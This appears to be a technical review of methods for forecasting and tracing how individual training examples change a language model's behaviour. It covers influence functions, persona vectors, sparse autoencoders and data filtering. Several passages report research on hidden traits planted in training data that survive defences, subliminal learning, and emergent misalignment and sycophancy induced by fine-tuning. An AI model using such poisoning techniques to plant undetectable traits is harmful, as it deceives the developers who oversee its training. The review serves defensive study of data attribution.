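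Anthropic tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. It built datasets that would induce these traits, sometimes indirectly. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, increased all three. The projection difference, computed before training, predicted well which datasets would induce which traits.

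Anthropic scored individual samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring samples usually showed less. This remained true after a language model removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring samples looked harmless, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged made-up facts.

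This test shows that the individual scores contain information, but it measures the effects of whole groups, and even weak scores can separate large groups. Suppose the scores and the true effects both follow bell curves and have a correlation of only 0.2. The top 1% of samples by score would have an average effect about half a standard deviation above the mean, which would be obvious in a large group. But about 30% of those samples would have a below-average effect, so the score would be weak evidence about any one of them.

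The disputed conversation might score highly for sycophancy if the assistant gave in to the user's argument, but the sycophancy vector doesn't capture what the argument was about. A conversation about football could get the same score. The operator would learn that the assistant might become more agreeable, but not that it might give bad advice about two particular medicines.

### When a projection approximates an influence score

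A projection difference involves no gradients, so it may seem unrelated to the influence function. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how the two are connected. They take the influence formula for adding an example z and replace the probe-set measurement with c, the model's activation along v on a test prompt:

−∇c(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Three simplifications turn this into a projection difference:

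1. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix.
2. Assume that any parameter change has the same effect on the activations for the test prompt as on those for the training prompt. The score then depends only on v and on how the training loss changes with the activations.
3. Assume that training would move the activations from those of the model's own response towards those of the training response.

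A forecast that assumes training and test prompts respond alike can have the wrong sign. In the earlier example, training changes the activations by (2, −1), which gives a score of +0.4. If only the change in the second entry carries over to the test prompt, the actual effect is 0.8 × −1 = −0.8.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets (opinions, medical advice, computer code and maths answers), each half harmless and half harmful. They ranked the examples, retrained models without the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and measured traits such as evil. On opinions and medical advice, which were close to the test questions, projection methods were better than ordinary influence functions at identifying the examples that caused evil. On maths answers, which were much further from the test questions, projection differences were less reliable than influence scores. A simpler projection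 that leaves out the model's own response sometimes failed completely.

This is what we would expect if the main source of error is the assumption that training and test prompts respond alike. Concept Influence, which keeps the gradients and the curvature but measures the trait through v, did best on all four datasets. Its scores also agreed more closely with the projections than those of ordinary influence functions did, so a large part of the difference between methods comes from what they measure.

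Projection differences took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. At those speeds, 10,000 conversations would take about 24 minutes with projections and more than three hours with influence functions. The operator could therefore use projections to screen every conversation for bad medical advice, since the training and test prompts would be similar. Gradients would be worth the extra time for checking whether a conversation about medicines might change the assistant's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

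### Forecasting without naming the trait first

A persona vector covers only a trait that somebody has thought of. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that, even then, the standard procedure can't extract the directions for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request or using bold text, so they can serve as a ready-made list of things to check.

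Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use these features to forecast the effects of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the "chosen" one over the "rejected" one. They proceed as follows:

1. Record which features are active in each response.
2. Group features that tend to appear together into clusters.
3. Group pairs of responses that involve similar concepts, whichever response was chosen.
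4. For each group of pairs, calculate how much more often a cluster's features appear in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

Suppose the figure for a "refusal" cluster is −0.4 in pairs about crime fiction and +0.1 in other pairs. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.5, so the forecast is that training will make the model less likely to refuse requests about crime fiction. The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

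Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. They collected responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how the activity of each feature cluster changed. The R-squared between predicted and actual changes was 0.9, but it was 0.58 when they forecast changes for particular kinds of prompt.

The 0.9 therefore refers to clusters of internal features, not to behaviours that a person or a judge model rated. Bhalla and colleagues describe both figures as correlations, so they may not show whether the forecast effects were the right size. Testing on prompts from the training dataset also made the task easier than forecasting the model's behaviour on other prompts.

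Some of the forecasts matched behaviour. The method predicted that training on Dolci would make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and standard safety tests confirmed it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's account of the same research, reports that general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change after training, but the model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Few developers would have thought to include such questions in a probe set.

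The groups behind these narrow effects often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs. The disputed conversation is one in 10,000, a tenth of that share, and it has no rejected response. The operator could fill that gap with the assistant's own response to the same prompt, as the projection difference does. The comparison would then list features the conversation might strengthen, without the operator having to name a trait first, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test their forecasts on single examples.

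### Using the prompt in place of training

Language models can also adapt to examples in their prompt, which is called in-context learning. If an example affects a model's answers in similar ways whether it is in the prompt or the training data, the operator could put the disputed conversation in the assistant's prompt, ask about the two medicines, and treat the answer as a forecast of what the assistant would say after training on that conversation.

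In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with a sparse autoencoder to forecast how fine-tuning will affect school and university subjects. They put two worked examples from the training data in the prompt and find the 100 features that change most. Then they put five worked examples from another subject in the prompt and measure how much the same 100 features change. A large change suggests training will affect that subject strongly.

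For a model fine-tuned on 817 maths problems, 57 of the 100 features chosen using in-context examples were also among the 100 that training changed most. Two random sets of 100 from the autoencoder's 28,672 features would share fewer than one on average, so the examples helped predict much of what training would change inside the model.

The resulting scores had correlations above 0.7 with the actual changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. This held for three models trained on maths, and for one of those models when it was trained on computer code or health conversations instead. But the scores predict the size of a change and not its direction. After maths training, accuracy fell in nearly every subject, so the direction was easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which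 usually gives a higher figure than including the subjects in between. The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning, which doesn't provide correct answers to use as examples.

The evidence is weaker for forecasting what a model will say. When Sun and colleagues put each Outlandish text in a prompt instead of training on it, the link they had found after training between a keyword's probability and its spread almost disappeared for most keywords.

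Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several stand-ins for fine-tuning. They trained models to show one trait at a time, using 50 examples each, and measured how 23 other traits changed. Some of the side effects were hard to anticipate. Training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training it to claim that it was sentient often made it more power-seeking. These are the rank correlations between several forecasts and the actual side effects:

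| Forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 |
| Instruction in the prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts about itself | 0.23 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned model | 0.16 |

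The figures cover slightly different sets of models and runs, so small gaps between them mean little. The largest gap is that examples in the prompt worked well for a base model, which has only learned to continue text, but badly for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This gap is the most relevant to the operator because the assistant is much more like the instruction-tuned version. A direct instruction was a better stand-in, but to write one, the operator would have to know which trait the conversation teaches.

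Asking a model what training would do to it was also unreliable. Hunter and colleagues asked three models whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They tried a direct question, a prompt that first discussed how fine-tuning can select a persona, and a prompt that showed five training examples. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, while guessing "raise" or "lower" at random would be right about half the time when a trait does change. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted these models' changes correctly 64% of the time, so there is little sign here that a model has special insight into its own training.

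These experiments used 50 examples that all taught the same trait. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the change in that trait, and the side effects of a single conversation would be far smaller.

### Traits that no reader can see

Reading training data can't reveal a trait that the text doesn't express. *From Data to Behavior* describes how models trained on harmless-looking data, such as sequences of numbers, can pick up a preference for a particular animal or politician. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted hidden traits in training data, and the traits survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample. A judge model that reads the disputed conversation could therefore miss an effect like this.

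The activations may still contain a trace of the trait. *From Data to Behavior* tests this with a method that imitates training by injecting a summary of the dataset into the model:

1. Run each training example through the untrained model and record the activations at its last token.
2. Average these activations over the dataset, separately for each layer.
3. Give the model test prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal, and add the averages to its activations, multiplied by a coefficient α.
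4. Use the resulting answers as the forecast.

Building a persona vector requires examples with and without a named trait, whereas this summary comes directly from the training data. The operator still has to choose the test prompts.

The main test used four datasets that would give a model a preference for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had screened the text to remove any visible connection to these subjects, and neither a keyword filter nor GPT-4o detected the bias. For the language model Qwen3-14B, the shares of answers that named each subject were:

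| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, the forecast rise was only about a seventh of the real one. For New York City, the forecast was a rise, but the preference fell. Training on ordinary data also reduced that preference, to 0.8%, so most of the fall probably came from fine-tuning itself and not from the hidden bias. Injecting the dataset's average activations didn't reproduce this general effect of training.

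Even the accurate forecasts benefited from a choice that the operator couldn't make in advance. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. The result depends heavily on α, and large values make the model produce nonsense. With a summary of four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% when α was 1, 17.6% when it was 2, and zero when it was 3.

A separate test of unsafe answers raises another doubt. The training data were harmless instructions about safety topics, and training on them raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 41.85%. Without training, adding the summary at α = 1 raised the rate to 43.25%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 46%. Since both directions increased the rate, an increase doesn't clearly show which way training would push the model.

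The forecasts took 10% to 27% as much processor time as fine-tuning in the four comparisons the paper reports. They could therefore serve as an early warning about a whole dataset, especially if the operator sets α using datasets whose effects are known.

They are much less suited to the disputed conversation, which contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average for Monday's data. The operator could inject the activations from that conversation alone. The result with four Reagan examples suggests a small sample can contain some signal, but those examples came from a dataset in which every example had the same bias. *From Data to Behavior* leaves mixed datasets and the identification of single harmful examples to future research.

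## How do earlier and later data change what an example does?

Most of the methods so far give the disputed conversation one score for each behaviour. But the conversation's effect depends on what else the assistant trains on and in what order. Once the assistant is back in use, the effect also depends on how users respond to the changed model.

### Duplicates and combinations

Suppose two of Monday's conversations contain the same correct warning about the medicines, and either is enough to teach it. Suppose also that one conversation supplies a false claim and another teaches the assistant to drop its usual caution. The results might look like this:

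| Conversations in training | Correct warnings, duplicate pair | Bad advice, combining pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 2% |
| First only | 90% | 2% |
| Second only | 90% | 2% |
| Both | 90% | 30% |

Removing either duplicate alone doesn't change the rate of warnings, but removing both lowers it by 80 points. In the combining pair, each conversation is harmless alone, but together they raise the rate of bad advice by 28 points.

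Forecasts and traces are wrong about these pairs in opposite ways. If the operator forecasts by adding each conversation separately to Sunday's checkpoint, each duplicate seems to have an effect of 80 points, or 160 in total, and the combining pair seems harmless. If the operator traces by training on both and then removing one at a time, the duplicates seem to have no effect, and each conversation in the combining pair seems responsible for all 28 points.

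Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, calculate how large the discrepancy can be in least-squares models. For c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h:

effect of removing all copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

When a training set contains two copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.45, removing both has 11 times the effect of removing one. In the same model, adding the first copy produces 91% of the joint effect and adding the second produces the other 9%. An exact forecast of the first copy's effect is therefore ten times as large as the effect of removing either copy later.

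Hu and colleagues also show that effects can cancel, so removing the two examples with the largest individual effects can change the model less than removing only one of them. Recalculating every score after each removal captures many of these interactions. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an efficient way to find the most influential group of a chosen size, but only for effects with a particular mathematical form, such as those in some regression models.

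Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive a correction that also works for additions. Let d(a) and d(b) be the estimated parameter changes from adding examples a and b separately, and let H be the Hessian of the probe loss. Then:

joint effect ≈ effect of a + effect of b + d(a)ᵀ H d(b)

Suppose the probe loss is ½(θ − 1)², θ starts at 0, and each of two examples raises θ by 0.6. Either example alone lowers the loss by 0.42, so their separate effects sum to 0.84. Together they move θ to 1.2, past the minimum at 1, and lower the loss by only 0.48. The correction of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 exactly accounts for the difference.

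For classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected scores ranked the effects of removing groups of examples substantially better than plain sums did. However, the formula still adds the two parameter changes as if neither example affected the other's, so it doesn't capture the redundancy in the least-squares case, where the second copy moves the parameters less than the first.

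### Attribution decay

Large datasets usually contain many examples that can stand in for one another. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes a study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford of how this affects image generators. They found that the more data a model trains on, the less any single source affects a given output, an effect they call attribution decay.

They studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of it to remove. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, explain how to remove a source exactly without retraining:

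1. Give each source a code of ones and zeros, with the same number of ones in every code.
2. Train several models separately. The first model trains on the sources whose code has a 1 in the first position, and so on.
3. Average the models' noise predictions to generate an image.
4. To remove a source, switch off every model that trained on it and generate the image again from the same noise.

With four models and two ones per code, a source with the code 1100 affects only the first two models. Switching those two off removes that source's effect completely, while every other source still affects at least one of the remaining models. With 22 models and 11 ones per code, there are 705,432 possible codes.

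For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured its distance from the most different version that removing any one source of training data could produce. A source could be one image, everything by one artist or every photograph of one person. One test removed each of 744 artists in turn. They did this for 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The distance shrank as an inverse power of the dataset's size, so each tenfold increase in data divided it by roughly the same factor.

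Switching off half the models also weakens the influence of the other sources, so the comparison differs from ordinary retraining. But MIT reports that the decay also appeared when the researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, and when they kept the removed fraction constant.

Dai argues that if removing any one source leaves an image unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the image to any of them. This argument doesn't hold for the duplicate warnings, because removing either one changes nothing even though the pair caused the behaviour. Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they had not considered removing several sources together. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reports Dai's view that a model could still produce something like a famous painting if traces of it remained in the data, such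 as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. Attribution decay therefore shows that most sources are replaceable, but they may still have had an effect as a group.

If a new conversation is unusual, no other example may teach the model the same thing. Suppose a model has a separate parameter for each topic and sets it to the average of the examples on that topic. One of 1,000 examples on a common topic has a thousandth of the weight in that average, but the only example on a rare topic completely determines that topic's parameter, however much data the model has on other topics. Real networks share parameters between topics, but Sun and colleagues found that showing a language model a surprising text three times could be enough to change its answers elsewhere, even when the model had already trained on a vast amount of text.

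The measurements also came from sampled images, which may rarely show what makes an unusual source unusual. Whether attribution decay occurs in language models is still unknown.

### The same example, early and late

Wang and colleagues, who measure the effect of removing an example from one step of one run, also derive a formula for how later data changes that effect. Let S(z) be the shift in the final parameters from leaving out z, and let g(z) be z's gradient when the model reaches it. For plain gradient descent:

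S(z) ≈ η g(z) − η × sum over later examples y of (g(y) · g(z)) S(y)

Each later example reduces z's effect to the extent that its gradient overlaps with z's. Suppose every conversation about the medicines has the same gradient, and the learning rate times that gradient's dot product with itself is 0.2. Each later conversation about the medicines then removes 20% of the remaining effect, so 33% is left after five. Conversations whose gradients don't overlap with z's leave the effect unchanged.

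Wang and colleagues used this formula to estimate the effects of examples throughout a training run of Pythia-410M, a small language model. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found that influence was very high for a brief period at the start, stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually. The first examples have large gradients and help determine how the model develops. Examples in the middle have smaller gradients, and plenty of later data can replace their effects, while the last examples have little training after them.

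They then used gradients to choose data while training the model. Choosing data only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing it throughout, and used less than a fifth of the compute. This supports the general pattern, but they compared individual estimates with real retraining only for a small network trained on handwritten digits. The operator probably wouldn't see the initial peak, because the assistant starts each night from a trained checkpoint.

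An example can also help at one stage of training and hurt at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later to separate mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but hindered it once it had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed the same reversal.

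They also removed examples during only short periods of training. Removing an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked. In Pythia language models, the estimated influence between opening and closing marks, such as brackets, changed from helpful to harmful as the models learned to distinguish them.

A trial update measures an example's effect only at the current stage of training, so a conversation that looks harmful now could be useful later. Differentiating through the whole run accounts for such reversals, but the total effect it computes can be close to zero when a large benefit at one stage offsets a large harm at another.

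### When the model helps to produce its next data

All the comparisons so far have used replay, which holds the later data fixed. Rege proves that an example's effect can have the opposite sign under recollection, in which the changed model gathers new data.

The proof uses a two-round bandit, a learner that chooses between two options, or arms, and learns from the rewards. Its only parameter is p, the probability of choosing arm A over arm B. After a reward, the learner changes the log-odds of A as follows:

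- If it chose A, it adds η/p.
- If it chose B, it subtracts η/(1 − p).

Without a reward, p stays the same. Take a case that satisfies Rege's conditions, in which A always gives a reward and B does so 95% of the time. The learning rate is (ln 3)/4 in the first round and 2 in the second. The learner starts with p = 25%, chooses A and receives a reward. The update adds ln 3 to the log-odds, which raises p to 50%. If the learner skipped this update, p would stay at 25%. The second round then has three possible outcomes:

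| Second round | Chance with first update | Final p with it | Chance without first update | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 50% | 98.2% | 25% | 99.9% |
| B, reward | 47.5% | 1.8% | 71.25% | 2.3% |
| B, no reward | 2.5% | 50% | 3.75% | 25% |

The average final p is 51.2% with the first update. Replay compares this with a learner that skipped the update but had the same second-round outcomes with the same probabilities. That learner's average is 51.6%, so the update appears to lower the final p by about 0.4 percentage points. This happens mainly because a reward for A has a larger effect when the learner was less likely to choose A.

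Recollection lets each learner make its own second choice. The learner that skipped the update chooses A a quarter of the time, and its average final p is 27.5%. The update therefore raises the final p by 23.7 points. Rege's theorem concerns small changes in the update's weight, for which the slopes here are −0.012 for replay and +0.246 for recollection.

### Why replay data can't settle the question

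It might seem that enough replays could reveal the effect of recollection. Rege rules this out with a family of simple environments. The learner's state after the first round is 0 if it makes the first update and −1 if it skips it. The second round then produces a 1 with this probability, and otherwise a 0:

1 / (1 + e^(−γ × state))

Here γ is a constant that describes how the environment responds to the learner. The final output is simply the second-round result.

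If the learner makes the first update, the probability of a 1 is 50% whatever γ is, so the logs look the same in every environment. Replay holds the second-round result fixed, so it always finds an effect of zero. But if the learner had skipped the update, the probability of a 1 would have been 1.8% with γ = 4 and 98.2% with γ = −4. Even a complete set of replays contains no information about γ, so it can't distinguish a large positive effect from a large negative one.

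Recovery is possible if the learner affects later data only through its actions. The analyst must know the update rule and the probability of each action. Later situations and rewards can depend on the logged history, but must not depend on the model's parameters in any other, unknown way. The original learner must have had some chance of producing every sequence that the altered learner could produce, and the analyst must be able to calculate the final measurement from the logged data's distribution.

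Under these conditions, the analyst can reweight the replayed results. Each sequence's weight is the altered learner's probability of taking those actions divided by the original learner's. In the bandit, the learner that skipped the update chooses A with 25% probability instead of 50%, so sequences with A get a weight of 0.5 and those with B get 1.5. The reweighted average is 27.5%, the correct average for recollection.

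### The assistant's next week

For the assistant, a situation is a user's message and an action is a reply. The operator can calculate the probability of each reply, and the log records the text users respond to, so the method could work in principle. It would fail if some users reacted to unlogged conversations, or if an undocumented filter selected conversations using the assistant's parameters.

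In practice, the operator observes only one Tuesday, while Rege's result assumes that the whole distribution of possible Tuesdays is known. The weights can also become extreme, because each one is a product of ratios, one per reply. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 replies gives a weight of about 21,000, so a few unusual logs could dominate the estimate.

Small learning rates make replay more accurate. In the bandit, Rege's bound on the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither arm's probability gets close to 0 or 1. But for a constant learning rate, the bound also grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so replay may be adequate for an assistant trained for a few more rounds but misleading for one trained for many more.

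Suppose the disputed conversation initially raises the rate of bad advice by 1 point, and training on fixed later data leaves 80% of the effect each night. Replay predicts an effect of 0.21 points after seven nights. Now suppose users repeat some of the bad advice in their own conversations, and each point of bad advice adds 0.3 points through the next night's data. The effect then grows by 10% a night and reaches 1.95 points. If users instead correct the assistant, and their corrections remove an extra 0.5 points for each point, the effect nearly disappears within the week.

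Rege also defines a compromise between replay and recollection. It lets the later data change in response for a limited number of rounds, then fixes how users respond. The operator could use this to forecast Tuesday's response without predicting the whole month, but would still need some evidence about how users behave.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which the operator gives some users the copy trained on the disputed conversation and others the control, then trains each copy on its own users' conversations. However, some users would receive the advice the operator is trying to prevent. Using simulated users would avoid that harm, but the forecast would then depend on how closely they behaved like real ones.

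## Does acting on these scores change what a model learns?

Suppose the operator ranks Monday's 10,000 conversations by predicted harm and drops the worst 100. A good LDS doesn't guarantee that this will make the assistant safer. The LDS tests predictions for random subsets of the data, but the operator acts only on the top of the ranking, where the scores could be wrong even if they are accurate on average. Even if the scores correctly pick out 100 harmful conversations, the other 9,900 may be enough to teach the same behaviour.

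The direct test is to remove or reweight the flagged examples, train the model, and measure the behaviour. This test needs a control run that drops the same number of examples at random, because training on fewer examples can change a model regardless of which ones are removed.

### Seven behaviours of an assistant

Rosser and Lee ran this test in 2026 on OLMo 3, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They started from a checkpoint that had been through "mid-training", a stage rich in maths, code and instructions, but not the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the usual data, and chose seven behaviours that set the result apart from the starting checkpoint:

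- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee scored every example for each behaviour with four kinds of method. The first was an influence function using EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC curvature approximation. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that detects the behaviour from a model's activations. The third compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations on each example with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour. In the fourth, a judge model rated each example. Rosser and Lee then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the same checkpoint,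 and asked 100 questions per behaviour.

Targeted removal of 10% of the data worked no better than random removal for any behaviour except refusal. At 25%, most behaviours still changed little. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained "valid" alongside words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

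Training on coding problems or reasoning problems alone still produced most of the behaviours, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal didn't increase. When Rosser and Lee trained on the coding data plus the examples ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned. This makes the evidence that those examples cause refusal much stronger, because removing them weakened the behaviour and adding them restored it.

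They offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Each example might teach a little of the behaviour, an extreme case of redundancy in which no small group is responsible. Or the model might have learned an assistant persona with these habits during mid-training, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brings it out. They favour the second explanation, partly because making the original checkpoint start its reasoning with "Okay," moved its behaviour towards the fine-tuned model's. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint without mid-training. But another test suggested that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering failed for that behaviour too.

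The experiment's small scale may also have hidden some effects. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 assistant. Part of each measured change could therefore come from the model learning to stay on task, which nearly any of the data would teach. Even so, the operator shouldn't expect to remove a habit the assistant already has by rejecting new conversations that display it.

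### Harmful data from a separate source

The same methods did much better when the harmful data came from a known source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed half the data:

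| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Removing examples at random lowered the rate by a quarter, so without that control EK-FAC would have looked useful. EK-FAC also removed more risky examples than the activation method but left twice as many misaligned answers. The number of harmful examples a filter removes therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it changes the model.

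Kowal and colleagues, whose datasets were also half harmful, found that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the "evil" trait for every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. These results show that the scores can be used to find a large body of data that teaches one thing, which is much easier than finding one conversation in 10,000.

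### Removing tokens in place of documents

A document may contain only a few harmful tokens. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token conversation state the false claim about the medicines, and each has a harm score of 5. If the other 990 tokens are slightly helpful, with an average score of −0.05, the whole conversation scores 50 − 49.5 = 0.5 and looks almost neutral. Dropping the conversation would remove the ten harmful tokens, but it would also remove the 990 helpful ones.

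In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried removing whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by their influence on toxic outputs, and retrained without the highest-scoring ones. Dropping up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made perplexity 21% worse and accuracy at predicting a passage's last word 13% lower.

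Their improved method works on tokens:

1. Split each document's influence into a score for each token, which is possible because the document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses.
2. Subtract each token's influence on harmless text, so that common words and punctuation don't score highly.
3. Find the top 1% of tokens, and give priority to documents that contain many of them.
4. Select these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data.
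5. Train as usual on the other tokens, but penalise the model for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

Across four models, this reduced the average of the worst toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. Coalson and colleagues also tested what happens if training merely ignores the selected tokens. These are the results for Pythia-410M:

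| Treatment of the training data | Chance of a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.5% |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% |
| Ignore the selected tokens | 26% |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 9% |

Ignoring the tokens accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction, and the penalty accounted for the rest. The reduction from ignoring tokens can't all be attributed to using tokens instead of documents, because the scoring also improved between the two tests. Making the penalty at least 1.5 times as strong as the normal loss destabilised training, and the models tended to repeat tokens indefinitely.

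The method's effect on general ability depended on when the researchers applied it. Using it to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch raised the model's perplexity from 17.83 to 23.01. When they used it to fine-tune existing models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and toxicity still fell by a factor of three or more. The nightly update resembles fine-tuning. Small models can also do the scoring. Scoring a billion tokens on one processor took 145 hours with the Llama model, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and other speed-ups.

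Matlin and colleagues point out that the selected tokens came from the same text used for training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method's findings carry over to new text. They also ask whether the method beats an ordinary token classifier once the compute for influence scores is included. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports the classifier approach, finding that filtering tokens with a classifier gave a better trade-off between removing unwanted abilities and keeping others than filtering documents did.

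In subliminal learning, a model picks up a hidden trait, such as a liking for dogs, from harmless-looking number sequences, so a classifier that reads the text has little evidence of the trait. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested influence scores on this problem in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three models and three animals for each. For one model, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest EK-FAC influence scores for "dog" transmitted the preference as strongly as training on all the tokens. For "elephant", the separation between high- and low-scoring tokens was weaker.

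Removing whole samples was less effective than filtering individual tokens for every method. Even at the token level, the lowest-scoring tokens sometimes produced about as much of the preference as the highest-scoring ones, so a filter could remove one source of the preference and leave another. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why the scores worked in some cases and not others. They also computed the scores from a model that had already trained on the data, so a forecast made before training would have less information.

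### Comparisons with simpler filters

An influence score is worth its compute only if it leads to better decisions than a simpler method. *DATE-LM* compared several ways of choosing a tenth of a pool of web text for a one-billion-parameter model. After 30,000 steps of earlier training, a short run on the selected text gave these average scores on seven tasks:

| Selection method | Average accuracy | Relative compute |
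|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.83% | 1 |
| Keyword search | 50.26% | 1 |
| Gradient similarity | 50.26% | 11 |
| Classifier for educational text | 50.63% | 1.07 |

Repeated runs varied by up to 0.1 points, so all three methods probably beat random selection. But gradient similarity took eleven times the compute and did no better than keyword search. In fine-tuning tests on exam questions, maths and reasoning, both gradient methods scored slightly below the random average on every task.

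The toxicity tests are closer to the operator's problem. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and asked each method to rank the unsafe ones first. A harder version added safe responses to similar requests, such as refusals. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would score below 0.01:

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe look-alikes |
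|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, gradient similarity with Adam's scaling | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The last two rows show results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Both methods lost much of their accuracy because they flagged safe examples that were similar in style to unsafe ones. Similarly, a screen for the false claim about the medicines might flag conversations that correct it, and removing those could make the assistant worse.

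Retraining gave a different ranking of the methods. *DATE-LM* removed each method's top 30 examples from the version without look-alikes. On one test, the eight-billion-parameter model's rate of seriously unsafe answers fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS and 27.3% with WildGuard, although WildGuard was much better at finding unsafe examples. Perhaps LESS finds the examples that affect the model most. However, training on no unsafe examples gave 32.0%, so chance must explain some of these differences. On another test, removing the examples chosen by activation similarity raised the rate from 60% to 74%, even though that method had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly.

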